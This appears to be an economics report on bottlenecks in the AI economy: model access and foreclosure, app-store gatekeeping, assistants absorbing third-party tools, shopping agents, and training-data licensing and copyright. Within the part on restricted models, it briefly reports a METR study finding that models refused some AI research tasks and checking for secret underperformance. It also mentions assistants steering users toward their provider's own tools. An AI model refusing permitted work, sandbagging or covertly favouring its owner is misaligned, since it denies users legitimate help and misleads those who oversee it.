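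Developers can also build abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United Arab Emirates and the United States as the most competitive places for data centres, largely because major projects there move fastest. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Similarly, the Emirates would fall to fourth if war in the Middle East delayed projects there by a year and a half.

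All these escapes work best before a developer has committed to a site. A company that is still choosing can make utilities and counties compete for its project, so the shortage is a bottleneck that raises its costs everywhere. Once it has bought the land, poured the foundations and ordered the chips, it may depend on one utility's schedule and one county's permit. The right to connect can then be a choke point for that project, even though no single utility or county could stop the industry.

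## Access to the strongest AI models

Most software developers pay a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for access to a model, rather than buying chips or connecting data centres to the grid themselves. They usually get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the model. The two people with the prescription app depend on such a company and may also end up competing with it, because it can use its own agents to build a similar app.

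AI model providers already compete with their own customers in coding tools. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts the market share of Anthropic's Claude Code at 54 percent of AI programming tools in early 2026. Cursor, Windsurf and Replit sold rival tools built on Claude models bought from Anthropic.

### Three ways to weaken a rival

Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control of an input to shut out or weaken rivals that depend on it. A model provider can do this without charging anyone more.

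The first way is to give rivals worse service. The provider might process their requests more slowly, set lower usage limits for them, or withhold features that its own product has. An app that takes ten seconds to answer will lose customers to one that takes two, even if both run on the same model.

A provider with a popular assistant can also steer users to its own products. If a patient asks the assistant to renew a prescription, the assistant can pass the request to the provider's own tool even if another company's tool would do the job better. Besanson expects more of this steering where the provider's tool is very profitable and outsiders can't see how the assistant chose.

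Finally, the provider can reserve its strongest model for itself or chosen partners. Everyone else gets a weaker model, even if the service is good. Competition on speed or price doesn't close that gap, which lasts until the provider releases the stronger model or another developer matches it.

### When unequal service pays

Besanson sets out a condition for the first of these. In the model, one provider sells access to rival developers and also sells an app of its own. An app's quality depends partly on the service it gets from the AI model and partly on its developer's work. The provider gives its own app better service than its rivals' apps if

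α*m*·*s*_U[(1 − *s*_U) + *s*] > *p*ρη/*q*.

The letters ρ and η have new meanings here, unrelated to the earlier formulas.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Share of an app's quality that comes from the model service |
| *m* | Provider's profit on each sale of its own app |
| *s*_U | Market share of the provider's app |
| *s* | Market share of each rival app |
| *p* | What a rival pays the provider for access |
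| ρ | Probability that a rival uses the provider's model |
| η | Percentage rise in that probability when service improves by 1 percent |
| *q* | Quality of the service that rivals receive |

The left side is the provider's gain from a slightly wider gap between the two levels of service. Under the model's demand formula, a small improvement in the provider's app raises its market share by *s*_U(1 − *s*_U) times the improvement. A small decline in one rival's app raises the provider's share by *s*_U*s* times the decline. Multiplying by α and *m* converts both effects into profit. The right side is the access revenue the provider loses when worse service drives rivals away.

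Suppose α = 0.6, *m* = 10, *s*_U = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1. The gain is 0.6 × 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.44. If *p* = 2, ρ = 0.8, *q* = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the loss is 1.0, so unequal service is profitable. If rivals can switch more easily and η rises to 1, the loss doubles to 2.0 and unequal service is no longer profitable. These values are illustrative, and only η changes in the example. In a real market, easier switching would also change market shares and the quality of service.

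The condition is about a provider favouring its own app, which is milder than sabotaging a rival's. Of the 1.44 gain, 1.26 comes from improving the provider's app and only 0.18 from making a rival's app worse. Even at η = 0.5, cutting a rival's service would lose the provider 1.0 in fees and gain it 0.18 in sales, so the provider would do it only if the cut also saved at least 0.82 in computing costs, which could happen during a chip shortage.

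The number η also combines two responses that affect the provider differently. The provider loses a rival's access fees whether the rival closes or switches to another company's model, but the rival keeps competing only if it switches.

Besanson applies the model to real companies and finds the strongest motive at Google, followed by OpenAI. This ranking deserves little weight. Google's estimated service gap is 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with the values listed for Google, the formula gives a gap of at most about 0.05 at any market share. Besanson presents the figures as a rough comparison of risks and says many of the inputs are judgements.

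A provider has more reason to treat developers well while they are choosing a model than after they have built products around it, so worse treatment is more likely later. In the spring of 2026, developers complained that Claude Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A capacity shortage or a change in users' requests could have looked the same from outside.

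As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than it gave rival tools. Auditors could test for such favoritism by sending identical requests through a provider's own product and through its API at the same time of day, then comparing delays, errors and limits over several months. They would have to allow for legitimate differences, such as instructions the provider adds to its own product.

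### Customers who lost access

Outright refusals are easier to find. In June 2025 Anthropic cut back Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter article with ChatGPT's byline, reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the possible purchase was a major reason for the cutback.

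Two months later Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said OpenAI had used Anthropic's coding tools in a way that broke a contract term against building competing products. OpenAI acknowledged the cut-off and said Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

Such terms protect a supplier from customers who would copy its model, but it is hard to say what counts as copying. Hetzscholdt points out that a start-up comparing several models, or building a product close to its supplier's, has to guess whether the supplier will object. Guessing gets harder as software becomes cheaper to build, because the supplier can enter new markets quickly. A legal research tool might not compete with its supplier when the contract begins, but it would after the supplier released something like Anthropic's legal plug-in.

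The largest public case began in August 2026, after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed shut-off date of 12 November, and would not provide future models such as Astra. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms, citing Elon Musk's admission under oath that his AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated them. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership.

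Cursor had little to fear from OpenAI's cutoff, partly because competitors have a reason to step in when a provider refuses a good customer. OpenAI's models also handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, co-founder Michael Truell said, according to 鲍's *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*. The same day, Anthropic's Tom Brown said his company would add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI business in July.

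A smaller coding company might find this less reassuring. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all sell their own coding tools, so a start-up that switches between them still depends on a competitor. The law may not help much either, because Europe's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those a provider drops (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

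### Models that few people can use

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to all its paying customers, who include more than 300,000 businesses, but limited a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about a dozen partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. It had warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Besanson estimates a gap of 25 to 40 percent between the two models on cybersecurity tests.

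A restriction like this can protect the public and still give the chosen partners a commercial advantage. Besanson suggests three conditions to distinguish a genuine safety restriction from foreclosure: the provider explains its reasons, admits everyone with a comparable need, and publishes the conditions for a wider release. Glasswing appeared to meet them in April. Its partners included Google and Microsoft, which a company trying to weaken its strongest competitors would probably have left out. Smaller security firms outside the programme still had to compete using a weaker model.

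Anthropic tried a wider release in June, but this time the US government stopped it. Days after the company unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI also agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

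For a few weeks, one government could decide who used new models from two competing companies, much as China decides who can import its gallium. Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI would not have helped a customer the government had refused.

A provider can also release a model widely while holding back some of its abilities. When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it said it had deliberately limited the model's progress in skills that could speed up frontier AI development. Hetzscholdt lists two examples, optimising software for accelerators and improving the design of language models. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.2 was about as good as the earlier Opus 5.5 in these areas.

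This also matters for Nvidia's position, because customers need well-optimised accelerator software to move to a rival's chips. The limits might slow them down, although Opus 5.5 is already a capable model. In November 2026 METR found that models often refused a handful of AI research tasks, but found no meaningful sign that they were secretly doing the work badly. METR said its methods could miss sophisticated cases.

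### How many suppliers there are

Measured by use, models don't look like a choke point. Akimitsu calculated a concentration index of 1,149 from the 20 July 2026 activity on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. About a dozen providers shared that activity. The largest had 19 percent, and no other reached 16 percent. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent.

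Akimitsu warns that the figures cover one platform on one day. OpenRouter's users are also unusual because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch between models. A bank that contracts directly with Anthropic would not appear in the figures. Measuring activity also gives cheap models more weight than measuring spending would. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much per unit of use as the American ones, their 66 percent of activity would be only about 17 percent of spending.

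The market is more concentrated under other definitions. Besanson cites an estimate that Anthropic has 32 percent of business use of language models through APIs, OpenAI 25 percent and Google 20 percent. Those three shares alone bring the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to 2,049, above the 1,800 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. For AI programming tools, Claude Code's 54 percent share puts the index at 2,916 or more. The dozen suppliers on OpenRouter are real alternatives, but many businesses seem to consider only a few of them good enough.

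The index is even higher when calculated by country instead of by company, and it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026. Of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's data for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. China could tell its developers to stop publishing their models, as the United States told Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but neither government can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

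Open-weight models limit a closed provider's power only if they are good enough for the job. The best ones are some months behind the strongest closed models. They are good enough for the two people with the prescription app, because a model from earlier in the year can write a simple app and answer routine questions. If their provider cuts them off, they can pay one of several companies to run an open-weight model for them, so they would still need computing power but wouldn't need a particular developer's permission.

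A gap of a few months matters much more to a company that sells a coding agent, because its customers can compare it with Claude Code the same day. It also matters to a security team whose attackers may have a newer model. Both need the strongest model now, and only a few companies can supply it. The gap with a restricted model such as Mythos Preview can be even larger, so comparisons with publicly available models understate what those companies can withhold.

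Good models therefore have too many providers to pass the test of few holders, but access to the strongest model can pass all four tests for certain buyers. As software becomes cheaper to build, demand for models rises, which strengthens the position of the strongest model's provider. Providers also gain more markets in which to compete with their customers.

### The cost of leaving a coding tool

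A company with several possible suppliers may still find it hard to leave its current one. One source of the lock-in Schieferdecker warns about is the material agents work from. Specifications and engineering guidelines, which people used to write for each other, are becoming instructions for agents. Agents also produce plans and stored memories that guide later work.

Cursor's users had some protection, because they could connect the program to OpenAI with their own API key. But Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, notes that several of Cursor's most convenient features need model access that runs through Cursor itself, so a personal key doesn't restore them. The newsletter advises developers not to let their prompts, project rules, tests and agent workflows depend on a single provider.

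Agents can help a company switch models by rewriting the code that connects its product to the model, and middleware already lets developers send requests to different providers without changing the rest of their code. But the company still has to repeat its accuracy tests and explain to customers why the product behaves differently. Even a model that is better on average may make unfamiliar mistakes, for example with medicine names.

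Suppose a firm could save $1,000 a month by changing providers. Rewriting the connections used to cost $20,000 and now costs $2,000 with an agent, but testing still costs $15,000. The firm would recover the cost of switching in 17 months instead of 35, though the cheaper provider might raise its prices before then. In Besanson's condition, agents would raise η, but by less than the fall in coding costs suggests.

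### Who earns the lasting rent

Economists disagree about whether trained models will keep earning high returns. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) argues that the lasting surplus from automation goes to the owners of AI intellectual property. Competition holds down the return on robots and data centres because companies can build more of them, but the owner of a model can keep charging a licence fee. In Wossnig's main simulations, this rent is about an eighth of all output, and it could at least double if owners gain pricing power as AI becomes essential.

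The eighth is an assumption in Wossnig's simulation, so the result can't show that the rent would survive competition. Restrepo's model, in which nearly all income eventually goes to computing power, leaves no such rent for the owner of the trained model. The two predictions differ largely because Wossnig gives owners a durable right to charge for their models, while Restrepo assumes competitive markets.

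If models become interchangeable, buyers will choose the cheapest one that can do the job. Something similar happened to IBM in Christensen's account of the computer industry. The price of solving a fixed set of coding exercises has fallen steeply, as one would expect if older abilities were becoming commodities. But more efficient models could produce the same fall without much competition, so prices alone don't establish whether models are becoming interchangeable.

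Profits don't settle the question either. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 and Nvidia's high margin suggested that suppliers of computing power were collecting the rent. But a model developer spends much of what it earns from one model on building the next, which makes the existing model look less profitable than it is. Anthropic's customers also kept paying for its models when they could have downloaded others for free, so they evidently didn't regard the models as interchangeable.

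Both views can be right about different periods in a model's life. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on a model and earns $1 billion a month after running costs until a competitor matches it and prices fall. A nine-month lead brings a $3 billion profit, a six-month lead only recovers the $6 billion, and a three-month lead loses $3 billion.

Developers can extend their leads by keeping their models' parameters secret and by stopping competitors from training on their models' answers (distillation). Musk's admission about xAI concerned distillation, which suggests that contract terms do not always prevent it. A developer that stayed ahead through several generations of models could earn a lasting rent even if each model became a commodity within a year.

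## App stores, search and AI assistants as routes to users

The two people with the prescription app now have a working product and a model to run it on, but patients still have to find it. Suppose agents cut the cost of building the app by 95 percent, from $100,000 to $5,000, while winning 10,000 customers still costs $50 each, mostly in advertising. The total cost falls by only 16 percent, from $600,000 to $505,000, and the share spent on reaching users rises from 83 to 99 percent.

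Even that saving may not last, because competitors can also build a renewal app for $5,000 and will want the same patients. If their advertising raises the cost of winning a customer from $50 to $59.50, the increase will cancel out the whole $95,000.

Most patients need only one renewal app and stop looking once they find one that works. Agents can write advertisements, and the number of apps can double in a year, but the time people have to look at advertisements and try apps hardly changes. Attention therefore resembles the well-placed land in Song's model, although nobody owns attention.

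Several companies sell access to users' attention. Apple and Google, for example, sell advertisements in their app stores' search results, and when more developers bid for the same places, the price can rise without either company refusing anyone. Users' limited attention is a bottleneck, but the possible choke points are app review, store fees, default settings, search rankings and an AI assistant's choice of tools.

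### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues counted new software in four online stores. For three of them, they also measured use by adding up the ratings (on Apple's store) or installations (on Google's two stores) that each month's new apps received in their first three months. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, which are often preinstalled.

| Store | New apps per month before | New apps per month in 2026 | Total early use of new apps |
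|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025) | About 60,000 | Flat |
| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before |
| SourceForge | No acceleration | No acceleration | Not measured |

Coding agents may not explain all of this growth. The number of new Chrome extensions began to climb in 2024, before agents spread, and Google Play was recovering from a long decline. The jump is clearest in Apple's store.

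The extra apps might have been useful to small groups of people even if total use stayed flat. To check, Demirer and colleagues measured the share of new apps that found almost no audience. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent during 2025. At the higher rate, developers have to release 50 percent more apps for the same number to reach ten ratings. In the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

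Demirer and colleagues conclude that better matches between apps and users can't explain the pattern. That is probably too strong for the App Store, since an app with 300 satisfied users may get fewer than ten ratings. The conclusion is harder to dispute for Chrome, where nearly a third of new extensions attracted almost no users.

The new apps may be poor. An agent can build an app that a store will accept, but somebody still has to test it, polish it and change it after watching people use it. Or the apps may be good but people may be slow to find them, because search results and recommendations can show only a limited number. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their data end in early 2026, so they can't see whether apps from late 2025 found an audience later. If those apps did, that would be good evidence for slow discovery.

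Reports differ on the quality of the new apps. *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store*, from the Apple news site MacStories, describes a surge of pitches from developers since late 2025 with no clear fall in quality. But a developer who writes to a reviewer has probably worked harder on the app than most. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* reports complaints about clones of popular apps and apps that don't work as advertised. Poor quality and slow discovery may also make each other worse, since people who have tried several bad apps have less reason to try another.

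Newer counts show the same gap between supply and use. The research firm Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new App Store apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to The Information. TechSpot reports that Sensor Tower counted almost 560,000 in the first half, which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter. Mendes (2026) reports in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* that downloads rose by only 2 percent.

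The exact growth rate is uncertain, because another firm, Appfigures, put the first-quarter rise at 60 percent. Some of the growth is a recovery, since new releases fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024. The annual record is still the 890,000 releases in 2016, though 2026 is on course to beat it.

### Apple's review queue

In most of the world, the App Store is the only real way to distribute an app to iPhone users (Burkhardt, 2026, *Apple needs a better solution for the App Store's vibe coding flood*). For a developer whose customers use iPhones, Apple's approval passes all four tests of a choke point. For example, Apple held back updates from Replit and Vibecode.

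The surge in new apps has given Apple more reasons to reject them. In June 2026 it tightened its rules against apps that add little to the store, and *Apple clears the clutter out of the App Store* (Hardy, 2026) describes it removing low-value software. In October it added rules on deceptive submissions and harmful content, according to *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026). Users benefit when Apple removes clutter, but deciding whether an app adds value takes judgement, and Apple makes that decision about apps that may compete with its own.

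Small game studios say Apple now takes much longer to approve their apps. Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026) describes a developer with five apps that had waited more than a week for Apple's approval, though Google had approved them within 24 hours. Other developers complained of automated rejections and of reviewers treating ordinary game mechanics as signs of copying. Apple replied that it was handling 378,000 submissions a week, with reviews taking 1.5 days on average and minor updates taking 14 hours.

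Both accounts can be true. Sensor Tower's second-quarter count averages about 25,000 new apps a week, or 7 percent of Apple's weekly submissions. If, for illustration, new apps waited two weeks and everything else waited 14 hours, the average would still be about 1.5 days. Apple's average is therefore a poor measure of how long a newcomer waits.

Apple has also prioritized updates to existing apps. This protects people who already rely on those apps, but it means newcomers face most of the delay. A studio with a five-year-old game told Mobilegamer.biz it had noticed no change. The studios that complained asked to remain anonymous to protect their relationships with Apple, which is a small sign of Apple's power over developers.

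Google has less power than Apple to block apps. The developers reported no similar slowdown at Google Play, and Android users can install apps from outside Google's store. A developer whom Google rejects loses the easiest route to Android users, but Apple's rejection usually leaves only the web browser.

### Fees, default settings and search rankings

Suppose each of the prescription app's 10,000 customers pays $60 a year. A 15 percent store commission would come to $90,000 a year, or 18 times the cost of building the app. The commission depends on sales, so it doesn't shrink when agents make the app cheaper to write. For the same reason, Apple's fee income will barely rise if developers submit many more apps but users spend little more in total.

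A case over how much Apple may charge developers is before the US Supreme Court. In 2021 a federal judge ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to payment pages outside the App Store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27 percent on the resulting sales. Lower courts found that Apple had willfully defied the order, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to review that finding (Constantin 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*).

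Apple proposed a 15 percent commission in August, under a court order to cut its charges, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. For now, US developers pay Apple nothing on purchases through outside links. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) warns that this could change in 2027.

The case is between Apple and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite. AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026) argues that Apple did exactly what the judge had written. Thirty-two states and Washington, D.C., along with Spotify and Microsoft, have urged the Supreme Court to uphold the finding against Apple (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*). The Court will hear arguments on 11 January 2027.

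The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further. Since March 2024 it has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones, and it forbids Google from ranking its own services above competitors' in search results. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Developers in the EU can avoid Apple's store, but a new store, like a rival to Facebook, has to persuade many users to switch.

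Default settings are valuable for a similar reason. Most people could change the search engine on their phone in a minute, but many never do. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default in Apple's Safari browser, according to evidence in the US government's case against Google. A route to users can therefore be worth billions even when they could easily switch to a free substitute.

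In 2024 the judge in that case ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. His September 2025 remedy bars Google from making exclusive distribution deals for search or its Gemini assistant, and requires it to share some search data with competitors. Google may still pay to be the default. The ban on exclusive deals makes it easier for a rival assistant to get onto a phone, but the rival may have to outbid Google to become the default.

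### How an assistant can replace the services it calls

Suppose a patient asks a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, to renew a prescription, and the assistant uses the two developers' service to do it. The assistant is then a platform for reaching other companies' tools. Hydari and Muzaffar describe how the assistant's owner can weaken those companies even if anyone can connect a tool to it.

The assistant's owner can absorb the prescription renewal service by building renewal into the assistant. It can also demote the service by trying a competitor's first. Over time, it can learn enough to replace the service, because it sees which requests patients make, where the service fails and which answers patients correct. The owner doesn't need a contract with the developers to do any of this, because it controls where patients make their requests.

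Open protocols don't stop the owner of an AI assistant from deciding which tools it calls. The Model Context Protocol, a public standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, lets developers offer their service to several assistants without writing a separate connection for each. But the protocol covers only how an assistant calls a tool.

The developers may also tie themselves to one assistant without meaning to. If most of their patients come through ChatGPT, they will adjust their service so that ChatGPT chooses it. When OpenAI changes how ChatGPT chooses services, the developers have to start again, and their earlier work may be of little use with another assistant.

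Contracts limit what an AI assistant's owner can learn. Hydari and Muzaffar note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude business customers' data from training by default. That protection may not cover a small clinic whose staff use consumer accounts. Even under business terms, the owner can see which kinds of tool people use most, which is a good guide to what to build next.

Cheap software gives an assistant's owner more reason to absorb other companies' services. When copying a service cost $100,000, an owner who would earn $20,000 from the copy had little reason to build it. At $5,000, the copy is profitable. Small services used to be safe partly because large companies wouldn't bother to copy them, and agents are removing that protection. The two developers are in a better position if they offer something the owner can't generate, such as an agreement with a licensed prescriber.

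How often owners do this is much less clear, because Hydari and Muzaffar's argument is mostly theoretical. They give the example of OpenAI's plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services from 2023. Wolfram, which makes mathematical software, built one of the featured plugins. OpenAI later ended the plugin system, and Wolfram could not veto the decision.

Another example from OpenAI points partly the other way, because control of the conversation has not yet given the company control of the payment. In 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT and charged the seller a small fee. OpenAI now recommends that most developers send customers to an outside checkout, and only selected partners can take payment inside the chat.

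In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The proceedings address whether a rival assistant can work properly on a phone, but they do much less for the prescription service, which needs the assistant to choose fairly among services.

### Whether agents can go around the gates

Agents might also weaken the old gatekeepers. An agent that can use websites as a person does could compare ten shops and buy from the cheapest without its user ever seeing the shops' advertisements or rankings. A developer could put a service on the web for agents to find, without needing Apple's approval.

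The main legal test so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's optional assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store. It also objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent. If Comet had done so, Amazon could have blocked it.

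Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer hacking. A district judge granted a temporary ban in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned it in August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned for the court that the person using Comet was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's own servers never contacted them. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability.

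According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the decision may give AI developers some protection. In September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But Smith limited the decision to these facts and these two laws, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. He also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Amazon could presumably close the accounts of people who shop with agents, but it would be turning away its own customers.

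Amazon can also try to block agents by technical means. In September 2026 it blocked Meta's new Muse agent, citing security, privacy and transparency concerns, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so honest developers may be at a disadvantage.

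Amazon's security concerns may be sincere, but it also has commercial reasons to oppose outside shopping agents. Sellers pay Amazon to appear near the top of its search results, and an agent may ignore those paid placements. Amazon has its own shopping agents, too. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that Comet's assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method.

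Other retailers have allowed AI agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). A small shop may welcome any buyer an agent sends, while Amazon can refuse agents because so many shoppers already go there directly. The companies have yet to settle several issues, including the rules for agents and who pays whom (Bishop, *Amazon's fight with Meta*, 2026). It is also unclear whether many shoppers want an agent to buy things for them.

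App stores lose more power over software that people make for themselves, because Apple and Google can't charge them for reaching users they already have. The Hong Kong firm that built its own personnel system didn't need an app store, an advertisement or a search ranking, because its users worked at the firm. Much of the software that agents now produce is also made for the maker's own use.

Developers have a harder time bypassing app stores, search engines and AI assistants when their users are strangers. The prescription app could run in a browser, which would avoid Apple's review and commission, but patients would still have to find it. If they ask an AI assistant, the company that runs the assistant decides whether it mentions the app. That assistant may itself be an iPhone app that needs Apple's approval.

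Agents therefore shift some of a store's control over what people see to whoever owns the assistant, but the store still controls what people can install or buy there. Patients would be better off if they could easily try another assistant when theirs recommended a bad service. That will be harder once an assistant holds years of their conversations, their payment details and their list of medicines.

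## Data and systems of record

The list of medicines stored in an AI assistant's memory probably came from a clinic's database, and a prescription app needs the same list. "Data" can mean that list, the books used to train the app's model, or the log of what patients tap on the screen. Different people can withhold each kind, and some kinds are much easier to replace than others.

| Kind of data | Who can withhold it | What can replace it |
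|---|---|---|
| Text and media for training models | Publishers, record labels and websites that host other people's writing | Other works, older copies, text written by a model |
| An organisation's working records | The organisation, and the vendor whose software holds them | Almost nothing, because another firm's accounts are no use |
| Traces of how people use a product | The company that runs the product | Paid testers, simulated users, or buying a product that already has users |

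### What owners of training data earn

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly disclosed data deals. News was the most common type, with 26 deals, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. Only 16 deals disclosed a price. Those total about $677 million, so the total for all 73 must be higher.

Most of the money goes to companies that hold large collections, and little reaches the people who created the material. By early 2024 Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million and had paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts. Six of the 73 deals share revenue with creators, and the only one of those six with a published figure brought in $2,500.

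Few of these sellers could do developers much harm by refusing to sell. News Corp gets about $250 million over five years from its licensing deal, but a developer that couldn't license its newspapers could still train on other publishers' articles. Recorded music is closer to a choke point, because three companies control most well-known songs. But developers need those songs only for music generators, so a refusal wouldn't stop them from building a model that writes code.

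Licensing may do more to keep out small developers than to restrain large ones. Google can pay Reddit $60 million a year, which a start-up usually can't afford. If the law required a licence for all training, data owners would collect more money, and the few developers able to pay would face less competition.

Websites have also begun to charge the programs, called crawlers, that collect their pages. Sites could always ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers could ignore the request. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also began testing a way for sites to charge crawlers per page. The site answers a crawler's request with a price and sends the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site.

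At an illustrative one cent a page, a billion pages would cost $10 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. The charge might matter more for assistants that look up pages to answer questions, because they need today's news and so have to keep paying. Older pages are harder to charge for, since many developers already have copies. Publishers also have trouble refusing Google, because it uses the same crawler for its search results and the AI answers above them. A publisher that blocks the crawler also loses its readers from search.

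### What American courts have decided

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test in cases about training language models, and both ruled that the training was fair use.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but he warned that developers in many other cases would need permission. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depends on the facts of its case.

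Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed 91 percent of them. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Anthropic could have avoided the piracy claims by buying the books, since Alsup also allowed it to scan printed copies it had paid for. If each book cost $20, one copy of every book in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million. Under his ruling, authors can't stop a developer from training on books it has bought.

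Owners did better in September 2026, in the first appeals court ruling on AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to compete with Westlaw using an AI search engine. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded by how well they answered the question. The contractor's writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

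In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit held that copyright protected Thomson Reuters's headnotes and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. ROSS showed its users only passages from public opinions, but it had copied the headnotes to build a direct competitor that served much the same purpose. It could also have written its own questions from about ten million free opinions. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court answered that "ease is not a justification for copying."

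The free opinions also suggest that the headnotes were not a choke point, since ROSS could have replaced them at some cost. An agent could now draft the questions from the opinions for much less. But ROSS closed in 2021, too early to benefit, and cited the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic paid its copyright claim and kept growing, while a similar kind of claim helped to close ROSS, a small company, five years before the appeal was over.

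Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. ROSS's system wrote no text of its own, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Madigan (2026) argues that the ruling still matters for generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

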